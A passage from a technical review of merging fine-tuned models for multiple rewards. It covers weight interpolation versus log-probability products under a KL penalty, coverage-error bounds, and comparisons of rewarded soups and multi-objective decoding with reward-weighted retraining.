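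### Coverage error and the error in choosing λ

Setting λ = μ loses 0.9 compared with the best solution overall, for two reasons. The segment misses the Pareto curve, so even the best λ loses 0.257, which we can call the coverage error. The other 0.643 comes from picking the wrong point on the segment, and choosing the best λ removes it without further training.

The best λ has a simple formula. Let Δ₁ = R₁(θ₁) − R₁(θ₂) be the amount of the first reward that we lose by moving from its own optimum to the other one, and let Δ₂ = R₂(θ₂) − R₂(θ₁). Along the segment, the two rewards are below their maxima by λ²Δ₁ and (1 − λ)²Δ₂. Minimising the weighted sum of these shortfalls gives

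λ̄ = μΔ₂ / [(1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂],

and any other λ costs an additional

[(1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂](λ − λ̄)².

In the example, Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, so λ̄ is 10/14 = 5/7, and using λ = 1/2 instead lowers the weighted reward by 14 × (5/7 − 1/2)² ≈ 0.643. Rame and colleagues derive λ̄ for diagonal Hessians, but the calculation above works for any two quadratics. It requires only four measurements, one of each reward at each endpoint, so for real networks λ̄ is an easily computed starting point for a search.

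For μ strictly between 0 and 1, λ = μ is the best choice only if Δ₁ = Δ₂. A developer can make them equal by dividing each reward by its Δ before asking users for their preferences. "Equal weight" then means that losing 10% of one reward's range matters as much as losing 10% of the other's.

Both errors disappear if we move the second optimum to (3, 1) and keep both Hessians as they are. Then d = (2, 0), and Q₁d and Q₂d both equal (4, 0), so the segment is the Pareto set even though the Hessians aren't proportional. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 4, so λ = μ is also correct.

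If we move the second optimum to (1, −1), then d = (0, −2), Q₁d = (0, −4) and Q₂d = (0, −16). The segment is again the Pareto set, but λ̄ is 0.8 when μ = 0.5. Setting λ = μ scores −2.5, while the best solution scores −1.6. The loss is 0.9, as in the original example, but here all of it comes from the choice of λ. A test that only sets λ = μ therefore can't distinguish a family that misses the front from a perfect PCS whose best λ differs from μ.

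A search over λ, which is part of the rewarded soups procedure, would remove 71% of the loss in the original example. Xie and colleagues present the example as evidence that endpoints trained on single rewards are a poor basis for merging, and the remaining 29% of the loss supports their argument.

Plotting the interpolated rewards doesn't reveal the coverage error either. The rewards on the segment depend only on λ and the two Δs, so if we scale each reward to be 1 at its own endpoint and 0 at the other, we always get the same curve, from (1, 0) through (0.75, 0.75) to (0, 1). This curve bulges well above the chord whether the interpolated solutions are Pareto-optimal or dominated. To find out which they are, we have to compare them with solutions off the segment.

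### Lemma 3 and the eigenvalue ratio

Rame and colleagues bound the coverage error in their Lemma 3, which covers two quadratic rewards with diagonal Hessians. Let η₁ⱼ and η₂ⱼ be the coefficients of the squared deviation of weight j in the two rewards, such as 1 and 4 for y in the example. By the earlier formula for diagonal matrices, the best solution overall moves weight j by the fraction

λ̂ⱼ = μη₂ⱼ / [(1 − μ)η₁ⱼ + μη₂ⱼ].

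The best single λ is a weighted average of these fractions, and the coverage error measures how much they vary around it:

coverage error = Σⱼ pⱼ(λ̂ⱼ − λ̄)², where pⱼ = [(1 − μ)η₁ⱼ + μη₂ⱼ]dⱼ².

In the example, the fractions are 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y, and the values of p are 4 and 10. This gives 4 × (0.214)² + 10 × (0.086)² ≈ 0.257, as before.

A network has far too many weights to calculate this sum exactly, so the lemma summarises the curvatures in a single number, the eigenvalue ratio M. For each weight, divide the larger of the two curvatures by the smaller. M is the largest such ratio over all weights. It is 1 if the Hessians are equal, and 4 if some weight matters four times as much to one reward as to the other and no ratio is higher. M limits how far apart the fractions λ̂ⱼ can be, and hence how much they can vary. The resulting bound is

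coverage error ≤ μ²(1 − μ)²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / {[μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M][(1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂]}.

In the example, M = 4 and the bound is about 0.617, 2.4 times the true error. The bound is loose because M doesn't depend on which reward has the sharper peak. A ratio of 4 in either direction would allow fractions from 0.2 to 0.8, but here they only range from 0.5 to 0.8. Using the actual range in the same proof gives exactly 0.257.

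M also includes weights that don't differ between the optima. When we moved the second optimum to (3, 1), the coverage error fell to zero, but M was still 4 because of the curvature in y, and the bound was 0.36. For a network, M is a maximum over billions of weights, many of which may barely change in fine-tuning, so M could be huge even if interpolation works well.

When μ = 0.5 and the rewards are scaled so that Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 1, the coverage error is at most 0.028 for M = 2, 0.09 for M = 4 and 0.167 for M = 10. As M grows, this bound approaches 0.25. We can get a bound of 0.25 without the lemma, because the midpoint scores 0.75 on both rewards and nothing scores more than 1.

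The lemma holds for any two positive definite Hessians, not only diagonal ones, because a linear change of coordinates can make both diagonal at once, and interpolating before or after the change gives the same solution. Rame and colleagues note the narrower condition that it's enough for the two Hessians to share their eigenvectors. In the general case, M is the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any direction. For the earlier pair with Q₁ equal to the identity and Q₂ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), M is about 2.62. At μ = 0.5 the bound is 0.0167, which equals the true coverage error.

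The lemma is about weighted sums, but it also applies to how well the segment covers the front. For concave rewards, the largest coverage error over all μ equals the smallest ε for which the interpolated family ε-covers the front. To see why, take a vector v on the front. The smallest ε that covers v is the minimum over λ of the larger of the two shortfalls from v. The larger of two numbers is also their largest weighted average, so this is a minimum over λ of a maximum over μ. Because the rewards are concave in λ, the minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and maximum. For each μ, the minimum over λ is then the weighted sum at v minus the best weighted sum on the segment, and the maximum of this difference over all v on the front is the coverage error at μ.

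In Xie and colleagues' example, the coverage error peaks at about 0.30, when μ ≈ 0.36. Every trade-off on the front therefore has an interpolated solution that is at most about 0.30 lower on each reward. This gap is fairly small, given that the rewards vary by 8 and 20 between the optima.

For any two quadratic rewards scaled from 0 to 1 in the same way, ε is at most 0.25, half of what LMC alone guarantees, and it can come very close to 0.25. Suppose the first reward depends almost entirely on the weight x and the second almost entirely on the weight y. Each reward is highest when its own weight is 1, and fine-tuning starts from (0, 0). Each run changes the weight that matters to its reward and leaves the other near 0, so the endpoints are about (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores about 0.75 on both rewards, while (1, 1) scores nearly 1 on both. The two rewards hardly conflict,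 but averaging halves both weight changes, which loses about a quarter of each improvement.

This complicates one of Rame and colleagues' explanations for their results. Their soups did better relative to reward-weighted retraining when the rewards were similar, and worse when they conflicted. They suggest that more diverse rewards have more different Hessians, which raises M and loosens the guarantee. But M measures differences in curvature, and rewards can conflict strongly with equal Hessians or hardly at all with very different ones. If the second reward is exactly minus the first, every solution is Pareto-optimal, because any gain on one reward is an equal loss on the other. Their other explanation, mentioned earlier, holds up better: conflicting rewards pull the endpoints further apart, and the quadratic model becomes less accurate with distance.

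### How well the quadratic model fits real networks

In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the performance of merged networks is a quadratic function of the merging coefficients. They took an image model fine-tuned separately on up to eight classification tasks and added the task vectors to the pre-trained weights in varying proportions. They then measured the accuracy of a sample of the merged networks and fitted a quadratic for each task. The fit explained 95% of the variance in accuracy with two tasks, 98% with four and 87% with eight.

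They attribute the good fit to the small size of the task vectors, which were 1.1% to 1.7% of the size of the pre-trained weights. Small size alone doesn't guarantee a good fit, since changes this small were enough to turn a general model into a specialist. For measures with a fixed range, such as accuracy, they propose passing the quadratic through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it in that range. A sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the results about Pareto sets still apply.

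However, these fits cover only merged networks. They support using a quadratic to choose the coefficients, but the coverage error depends on what happens in the many directions that merging can't reach. With eight tasks, the merged networks that Li and colleagues chose with their fitted quadratics averaged 73.0% preference-weighted accuracy, compared with 89.1% for one network trained on all the tasks together. Plain averaging reached only 64.4%, probably partly because of the problem in the last example. Averaging eight networks shrinks each task vector to an eighth of its size, while Li and colleagues' coefficients don't have to sum to 1.

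A more direct test uses the curvature of the losses. Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* that plain averaging is the best merge if the Hessian of every task's loss is the identity matrix. With other Hessians, the best merge is the matrix-weighted average that describes the Pareto curve for quadratics. This average would do as well as retraining if the losses were quadratic and the Hessians were known.

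They compared both methods with a third, which approximates each task's loss using a mixture of Gaussians fitted to several training runs or checkpoints. The mixture can approximate the loss over a wider region than a single quadratic can. The table gives each method's best score across all the task weightings they tried. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

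| Model and tasks | Plain averaging | Hessian-weighted | Mixture | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, first set-up | 76.9 | 80.3 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Logistic regression, second set-up | 71.3 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-20, small images | 63.2 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| ViT-B/32, signs, aerial images and digits | 86.0 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 97.3 |
| ViT-B/32, satellite images, cars and scenes | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 84.4 |
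| RoBERTa, sentiment | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| Gemma-2B, translation | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.7 |

Taking curvature into account closed 25% and 37% of the gap between plain averaging and joint training for logistic regression, at most 20% for the image networks, 5% for RoBERTa and none for Gemma. The quadratic model could probably do better than these figures suggest, because Monzón Maldonado and colleagues mostly had to use diagonal approximations of the Hessians. An exact Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, too many to store for a large network.

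In logistic regression, Hessian-weighted merging fell 10 to 12 points short of joint training. Separate peaks can't explain this gap, because the model's loss is convex. The mixture did much better, which suggests that a quadratic fitted at each task's optimum becomes inaccurate further away. These errors matter most when the tasks have similar weights, because the best compromise is then far from every task's optimum.

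All of these experiments used supervised tasks. For networks trained on rewards, Rame and colleagues report one direct sign of a coverage error. In image captioning, they trained a third network on an equal mixture of two rewards and interpolated between it and each endpoint. This gave a better front than interpolating between the two endpoints alone, so the straight segment between them can't have been a Pareto coverage set.

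Reinforcement learning also differs from the quadratic model in that the endpoints usually don't maximise their rewards. Training may stop early, and it often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting network. With a penalty, the results above apply to the penalised rewards rather than the original ones.

The penalty makes the segment a better approximation to the penalised Pareto set because it adds the same matrix to both Hessians, which brings their ratio closer to 1. In Xie and colleagues' example, subtracting the squared distance to a starting point from both rewards changes the curvature coefficients for y from 1 and 4 to 2 and 5, which lowers M from 4 to 2.5. A stronger penalty lowers M further, but it also keeps the endpoints closer to the starting point, so each gains less of the reward it was trained on.

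## Language models: interpolating weights or log-probabilities

When language models are fine-tuned with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, an exact formula gives the best compromises between the endpoint models. It interpolates linearly between the logarithms of the models' probabilities, not their weights.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A language model gives each possible response y to a prompt a probability π(y). Fine-tuning starts from a reference model π_ref and usually maximises

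J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The KL term is zero if π equals π_ref, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under π_ref. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without this penalty, training can exploit flaws in a reward model, so that the measured reward rises while the answers get worse.

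For a fixed prompt, consider the policy

π_R(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_R).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so π_R is the only optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows this by the same steps.

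Now let the reward be a weighted sum, μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ. Because the preferences sum to 1, we can split π_ref into a product of its own powers:

π_ref exp(ΣμᵢRᵢ/β) = [π_ref exp(R₁/β)]^μ₁ × … × [π_ref exp(Rₙ/β)]^μₙ.

Each bracket is proportional to πᵢ, the optimal policy for one reward. The optimum for the weighted sum is therefore the normalised product of the single-reward optima, each raised to its preference. With two rewards,

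log π_μ(y) = (1 − μ) log π₁(y) + μ log π₂(y) − log Z_μ,

where Z_μ is the same for all responses. The right coefficient is λ = μ, so there is nothing to search for.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this formula into a method called multi-objective decoding, which keeps the endpoints as separate models and combines their predictions while generating a response.

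### What the product covers

The formula gives the best policy for every weighted sum of the rewards at one fixed β, provided that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses and each endpoint is the exact optimum for its own reward.

Under these assumptions the family is also a PCS for the penalised rewards Jᵢ(π) = E[Rᵢ] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Each Jᵢ is strictly concave in the probabilities, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the Jᵢ for some weights μ. The product policy for μ is the only maximiser of that sum.

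This doesn't make the family a PCS for the original rewards. The penalty can keep a policy below the Pareto front of those rewards, as an earlier example showed. A user willing to move further from the reference may find a policy outside the family that is better on every reward.

The endpoints also need the same β. If they were trained with β₁ and β₂, the product with coefficients 1 − λ and λ is optimal for a penalty of 1/[(1 − λ)/β₁ + λ/β₂]. For β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.2 and λ = 1/2, this penalty is about 0.133 and the first reward's preference is 2/3 instead of 1/2, so neither matches what the user asked for.

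Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* because users seldom know their preferences as numbers and because weighted sums miss parts of the front. Their method maximises one objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the others above chosen floors. Each objective is a win rate, the probability that people prefer an answer to an alternative. But the solution is again the reference policy times the exponential of a weighted sum, with weights the algorithm finds from the floors. Dividing those weights by their total turns them into a preference vector and changes the effective penalty. So in this setting, floors are another way to choose μ and β. They may well be easier for users, but they don't reach policies that weighted sums would miss at every β.

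### Three responses

Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. The rewards are R₁ = (2, 0, 1.2) and R₂ = (0, 2, 1.2), so the third response is a good compromise. The table compares the two endpoints with two ways of averaging them equally. The last column is the average of the two rewards, minus the penalty.

| Policy | Probabilities | R₁ | R₂ | KL | Average minus penalty |
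|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for R₁ | 0.631, 0.085, 0.284 | 1.602 | 0.511 | 0.241 | 0.816 |
| Optimum for R₂ | 0.085, 0.631, 0.284 | 0.511 | 1.602 | 0.241 | 0.816 |
| Averaged log-probabilities | 0.310, 0.310, 0.379 | 1.076 | 1.076 | 0.005 | 1.071 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.358, 0.358, 0.284 | 1.057 | 1.057 | 0.006 | 1.051 |

Averaging probabilities is the same as sampling from an endpoint chosen by a coin toss, so the third response keeps the probability it had in both. Averaging log-probabilities raises it to 0.379. This happens because each endpoint gives a very low probability to one of the other two responses, and averaging log-probabilities lowers the probability of any response that is unlikely under either model.

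The product is always best in the last column, but it doesn't always have the higher rewards. If the third response is worth only 0.3 on both rewards, the product gets 0.861 on each and the coin toss gets 0.903. But the coin toss has a larger penalty, and after subtracting the penalties, the product gets 0.816 and the coin toss gets 0.804.

### When interpolating weights gives the same result

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Averaging two models' scores therefore multiplies powers of their probabilities, as in the product formula.

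Suppose two models differ only in a final linear layer W, so their scores are W₁h and W₂h for the same internal activations h. Interpolating the layer gives the scores [(1 − λ)W₁ + λW₂]h, which is exactly the weighted average of the two models' scores. Shi and colleagues point out that a rewarded soup and multi-objective decoding are equivalent in this case. More generally, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proves that averaging weights and averaging outputs give the same result if the outputs are linear in the weights along the whole path between the two models.

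When earlier layers differ too, the scores are no longer linear in the weights. The two methods still agree approximately if the endpoints are close, by the first-order expansion given above. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found that the two methods produced almost identical curves between the endpoints when steering generated text.

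Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, use the approximation to build a test that requires no labels. They measure how much the merged model's log-probabilities differ from the reference's on a sample of tokens, then check how well a weighted sum of the endpoint models' own differences from the reference predicts those values. If a large share of the variance is unexplained, the merged model is outside the region where the approximation works.

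The KL penalty also helps explain why straight lines in weight space can work well. By the formula above, each penalised reward is a constant minus β KL(π‖πᵢ). Near the endpoint θᵢ, the term β KL(π‖πᵢ) is approximately quadratic in the weights, with curvature matrix βFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the Fisher information, a measure of how much small weight changes alter the model's probabilities. If both endpoints stay close to the reference and are trained on the same prompts, F₁ and F₂ are nearly equal. The curvature condition for a Pareto-optimal straight line then nearly holds, and λ = μ is nearly the right choice. If each reward has its own prompts, such as mathematics for one and code for the other, the two matrices can differ even when the endpoints are very close.

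### An example in which every interpolated network fails

Shi and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that weight interpolation is not guaranteed to produce optimal solutions in general. For the KL penalty, there exist a finite set of responses, a reference policy, a penalty strength, a set of rewards, a preference vector and a network for which no interpolated network is optimal for the weighted sum. The theorem does not establish how many networks and rewards behave this way.

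The proof uses three responses and three rewards, where reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others. The reference is uniform and β = 1. The network has a constant input of 1, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output score per response. In endpoint i, only neuron i is active, and it connects only to response i. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1.

Interpolating multiplies both of these weights by λᵢ, so the scores become (λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²). For preferences of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal scores are (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3) for some t, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the policy. The scores are squares, so t can't be negative. The coefficients λᵢ would then have to sum to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39, but they sum to 1. The soup therefore can't produce the optimal policy, which log-probability interpolation gives exactly. Since that policy is the only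 optimum, the soup isn't a PCS for the penalised rewards.

The loss in this example is small, however. The weighted reward minus the penalty is 0.370 for the optimal policy, 0.366 for the best soup, at about λ = (0, 0.3, 0.7), and 0.331 for the endpoint for the third reward. The best soup therefore achieves most of the possible gain over that endpoint, although it is not exactly optimal.

A symmetry of attention layers can cause much larger losses. These layers compute how much each token influences another from the product of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. But interpolating between the original layer and its reversed copy, with weight λ on the copy, multiplies both the queries and the keys by 1 − 2λ. At λ = 1/2 the product is zero, so the layer gives equal weight to every token it can use.

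Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factual accuracy. Interpolating their weights and interpolating their log-probabilities performed comparably. They then reversed signs in the last two layers of one model in a way that left its outputs unchanged. Weight interpolation did noticeably worse, while the combination of log-probabilities couldn't change. Fine-tuning from shared starting weights is very unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the experiment illustrates how weight interpolation can fail but isn't evidence about how it ordinarily performs.

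### Other penalties and imperfect endpoints

The product formula works because a policy trained with a KL penalty determines its reward for every response, up to a constant. Shi and colleagues extend the formula to other penalties of the form β E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where f is convex and the average is over the reference's responses. The interpolation is then linear in f′(π/π_ref) instead of in the log-probabilities. The extension requires f to be smooth and strongly convex, and to have a barrier, meaning that the slope f′ has no finite value at zero. The barrier ensures that the best policy never gives any response a probability of exactly zero. KL has a barrier, but the chi-squared and total variation penalties don't.

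Without a barrier, an endpoint may never produce some responses, and then it doesn't indicate how good they are. For example, suppose there are four responses and no penalty. The first has rewards (1, −1), the second has (−1, 1), and the third and fourth have (½, ½) and (0, 0), in either order. One endpoint always chooses the first response, and the other always chooses the second. If the two rewards are weighted equally, the response with (½, ½) is best, but the endpoints are the same whether that is the third or the fourth.

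Theorem 3 generalises the example to any penalty without a barrier and any method that combines only the policies, including multi-objective decoding. For any number C, there are rewards for which the method's result is worse than another policy by at least C.

Trained endpoints are never exactly optimal, even with a KL penalty. Theorem 4 assumes that each trained endpoint's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal endpoint's. If the KL divergence from the reference to every endpoint, ideal or trained, is also at most C, the combined policy loses at most 2β exp(C)L of penalised reward.

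We can drop the factor exp(C). Multiplying the policies changes each unnormalised log-probability and the normalising constant by at most L each, so every log-probability is within 2L of its ideal value and the loss is at most 2βL. But L applies to the worst complete response, and errors add up over its tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens can give L = 2.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares products and averages of several teacher models. It shows that one misleading teacher can suppress a correct response in the product by giving it a very low probability. Averaging the probabilities preserves the contribution of the teacher that was right.

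### Whole responses and single tokens

The exact formula multiplies the probabilities of complete responses. Computing its normalising constant requires summing over every possible response, so in practice multi-objective decoding multiplies the models' next-token probabilities at each step and chooses the token with the highest product.

Combining models token by token can give a different result from combining their probabilities for complete responses, because the correct probability of a token also depends on what can follow it. Suppose two equally weighted models both give the opening tokens A and B a probability of 1/2. After A, both models are certain of the same next token. After B, there are two possible continuations. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Combining token by token leaves A and B at 50% each. In the product of complete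 responses, the continuations of A contribute 1 and those of B contribute 2√0.09 = 0.6, so A gets 1/1.6 = 62.5%.

The difference can be large for real text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions both ways. They compared the scores with the model's probabilities after a single prompt asking for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for products of whole-completion probabilities and 0.090 for token-by-token products. The token-by-token version gave too much probability to generic completions such as "a great guy", because their opening words suited both prompts.

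The proposed remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several partial responses at once, weights each by how well the models jointly support it, and regularly replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. As the number of partial responses grows, the results approach the true product. Closer approximations usually had higher accuracy on the tasks tested. The experiments combined different prompts or different general-purpose models, so the effect could be smaller for reward-trained endpoints.

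Approximating the product more closely doesn't help in every setting. Di and colleagues show that over long responses the product can favour a wrong opening even if it ranks complete responses correctly. This can happen because an opening's probability includes that of all its possible continuations, and many mediocre ones can add up to a large total.

### Comparisons with rewarded soups

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with rewarded soups on several tasks, setting λ = μ for both. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model summarized Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, decoding had the better front for most preferences. Its front was also mostly above that of reward-weighted retraining, which suggests that the retrained models weren't optimal either.

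The helpful-assistant experiment used endpoints trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combining their log-probabilities during decoding clearly beat the soup of their weights for each pair of rewards, but did worse than retraining for harmlessness and humour. With all three rewards and equal preferences, decoding had an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the soup. This is the 12.8% gain in the paper's abstract.

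| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness endpoint | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness endpoint | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour endpoint | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Decoding, equal preferences | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Soup, equal coefficients | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Soup, λ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

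The 12.8% is weak evidence for decoding. A percentage gain in reward depends on where the reward's zero is, which is arbitrary for most reward models. If every reward were higher by 1, the gain would be 3.6%. A soup with other coefficients also has a higher average reward than decoding with equal preferences, and the humour endpoint alone beats both. These results don't contradict the theory, because the product is optimal only for the reward minus the penalty, and the humour model may have moved further from the reference. But Shi and colleagues couldn't measure the penalty for their method, since it picks tokens directly and doesn't define a policy to sample from.

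They report results for ten mixtures of the three rewards. Decoding had the higher weighted reward for seven of them, and the soup had the higher one for the other three, which all had a preference of at least 0.4 for helpfulness. For every mixture, the soup was more helpful, while decoding was more harmless and funnier. Neither method produced a result that dominates any of the other's, even when comparing results for different preferences. These data don't show that either front is better.

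Other tasks favour decoding more clearly. In the safety experiments, Shi and colleagues trained endpoints directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and of safer and less safe ones. Decoding generally had the better front under four penalties, though with the KL penalty it was slightly behind retraining. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated on several qualities, they stopped training early to test imperfect endpoints. With the KL penalty and equal preferences, decoding beat the soup on all five qualities, averaging 59.5 to 57.8. With one of the other penalties, the soup was better on three of the five.

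### The cost of running several models

Unlike a soup, multi-objective decoding can combine endpoints with different architectures, as long as they use the same tokens. However, it has to keep every endpoint in memory and run them all for each token. Shi and colleagues reduce memory use by storing each endpoint as a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to a shared model.

This allowed them to combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With a coefficient of 0.75 for the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, above the coding model's 41.7. With roughly equal coefficients, it scored 22.0, below all three models.

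Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the computation that products need or make them easier to train. *MATO* (2026) multiplies the predictions of one model under a separate prompt for each objective, so it needs no fine-tuned endpoints. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared network with a different learned prefix for each reward, plus one for a policy that represents failures on any reward. It adds the reward policies' scores and subtracts the failure policy's. All the policies run in a single batch, which keeps the delay per token close to that of one model, but memory and computation still grow with the number of policies.

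Unlike Shi and colleagues, they train the policies together, using responses generated by the policies' current combination. On science questions with rewards for correctness and format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for the best method that mixes rewards. Much of the gain came from following the format. With a different 3-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 69.3 to 68.7.

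Another option is to train one student model to imitate the product. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) shows that minimising the weighted sum of KL divergences from the student to its teachers is the same as minimising the KL divergence to their normalised product. The student takes as little compute to run as a soup, but each new preference vector requires another training run.

Distillation may not beat averaging weights. Liu and colleagues merged three specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions, fine-tuned from the same 3-billion-parameter model. They chose the coefficients by minimising the largest error in matching any specialist's log-probabilities. The merged model averaged 32.5 on their benchmarks without further training, compared with 30.9 for a student distilled for 600 steps.

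## How well interpolated networks cover the front in experiments

Nobody knows the true Pareto front of a large network, so researchers usually test an interpolated family by comparing it with reward-weighted retraining. This comparison can reveal gaps in coverage, but a good result is harder to interpret because retraining has gaps too.

### What a comparison with retraining can show

Suppose two rewards each run from 0 to 1, a retrained network scores 0.8 on both, and every interpolated network scores 0.75 or less on at least one. The interpolated family then has an ε of at least 0.05. Comparing the family with any network gives a lower bound like this, and testing more networks can raise the bound but never lower it. An upper bound would require knowing that no better network exists.

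Retraining comes closest to an upper bound for users whose utility is a weighted sum. If every run found the true maximum for its μ, and the μ values were closely spaced, the retrained networks would nearly form a CCS, and so would a soup that matched them. But retraining misses the trade-offs in a dent in the front, so a match is evidence that the soup forms a CCS, not that it forms a PCS. The difference may be small for language models, because they sample their answers and can imitate many of the random mixtures that fill dents.

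Real training runs don't reliably find the maximum or produce solutions spread along the front. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained nine networks on the task that trades fishing against collecting wood, with preferences from 0.1 to 0.9. The results mostly favoured one reward instead of following the preferences. Perfect training might have done the same, because the maximum of a weighted sum can jump between corners of the front as the weights change. Their method trains a single network that takes the preference vector as part of its input, and its solutions lay on the known front.

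He and colleagues also report a larger hypervolume than both soups and retraining for fine-tuned language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a front above both for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each case the developers of the winning method ran the comparison, so the margins may be overstated. But if the results are even roughly right, retraining does not reach the best achievable trade-offs, and a soup can match it and still be well below the Pareto front.

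The same caution applies when a soup beats retraining. If an interpolated network has a higher weighted sum than the network retrained to maximize that sum, the retrained network didn't reach the maximum, so the result is as much evidence of a weak baseline as of a good soup.

The compute needed to train comparison networks also limits these experiments. Rame and colleagues sometimes trained just one, at μ = 0.5, which tests only the middle of the front. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) leaves out some retraining results because of the compute they require, although its base model has only 0.6 billion parameters.

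### The original experiments

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for their language experiments, using low-rank adapters and a KL penalty. For captioning, they started from a network that was already among the best at describing photographs. The rewards were standard measures of overlap with human captions: BLEU1 for single words, BLEU4 for runs of up to four words, ROUGE for covering what the human captions contain, and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms.

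The table gives their main comparisons with retraining. Where they compared whole fronts, they measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with ordinary hypervolume.

| Task | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | completeness, faithfulness | soup 0.367, retraining 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | completeness, faithfulness | soup 1.176, retraining 1.186 |
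| Captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | 0.140 for both |
| Captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | soup clearly ahead |
| Captions | BLEU1, METEOR | retraining ahead |
| Image generation | two models of visual taste | soup ahead |
| Image generation | the same two, plus safety | retraining ahead |
| Humanoid walking | speed, speed minus effort | retraining slightly ahead at μ = 0.5 |

On the summaries, the soup left 8% more area than retraining in one case and 1% less in the other. The smaller difference could easily be noise. When Rame and colleagues repeated the captioning runs with different seeds, the fronts moved somewhat, but the interpolated rewards still exceeded the chord. The summary results are consistent with a soup that nearly covers the CCS with two training runs.

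They also tested the soup on answers to technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, and its front passed through the network retrained on an equal mixture of the two rewards. These tests were easier to pass because both reward models in each task judge whether an answer is adequate, and differ mainly in architecture and training. The two rewards therefore largely agree, which leaves little front to cover.

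For BLEU1 and ROUGE in captioning, the soup had exactly the same area as retraining, but adding a jointly trained network still improved the front, as described earlier. So even this tie, which looks like the best evidence for coverage, left room for improvement, and networks from the same training procedure could achieve some of it.

With BLEU1 and METEOR, retraining clearly beat interpolation. METEOR was unusual among the five captioning measures because fine-tuning on it made the others worse. Interpolation also failed in another captioning run, where the starting network had already been trained on a measure named CIDEr. Training on it again improved neither CIDEr nor the other measures, so that endpoint had no gains for interpolation to combine.

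For image generation, Rame and colleagues used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. One reward model was trained on 250,000 rated photographs, and the other on 3,500 real-life and anime images. The soup had a better front than the retrained networks. But at λ = 0.1 and 0.2 it also beat the first endpoint on that endpoint's own reward, so the endpoint was dominated and far enough from its maximum for averaging to help. The training was brief. They generated 10,000 images, kept the better-scoring half, and fine-tuned 10% of the weights on those. Retrained networks made in the same way presumably fell short of their maxima too, so the soup's better result is weak evidence about the Pareto front.

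Rame and colleagues then added a third reward, from a detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe for work. Retraining on all three rewards now scored higher than the soup. They suggest that the safety reward conflicts with the other two because the detector flags low-quality images less often.

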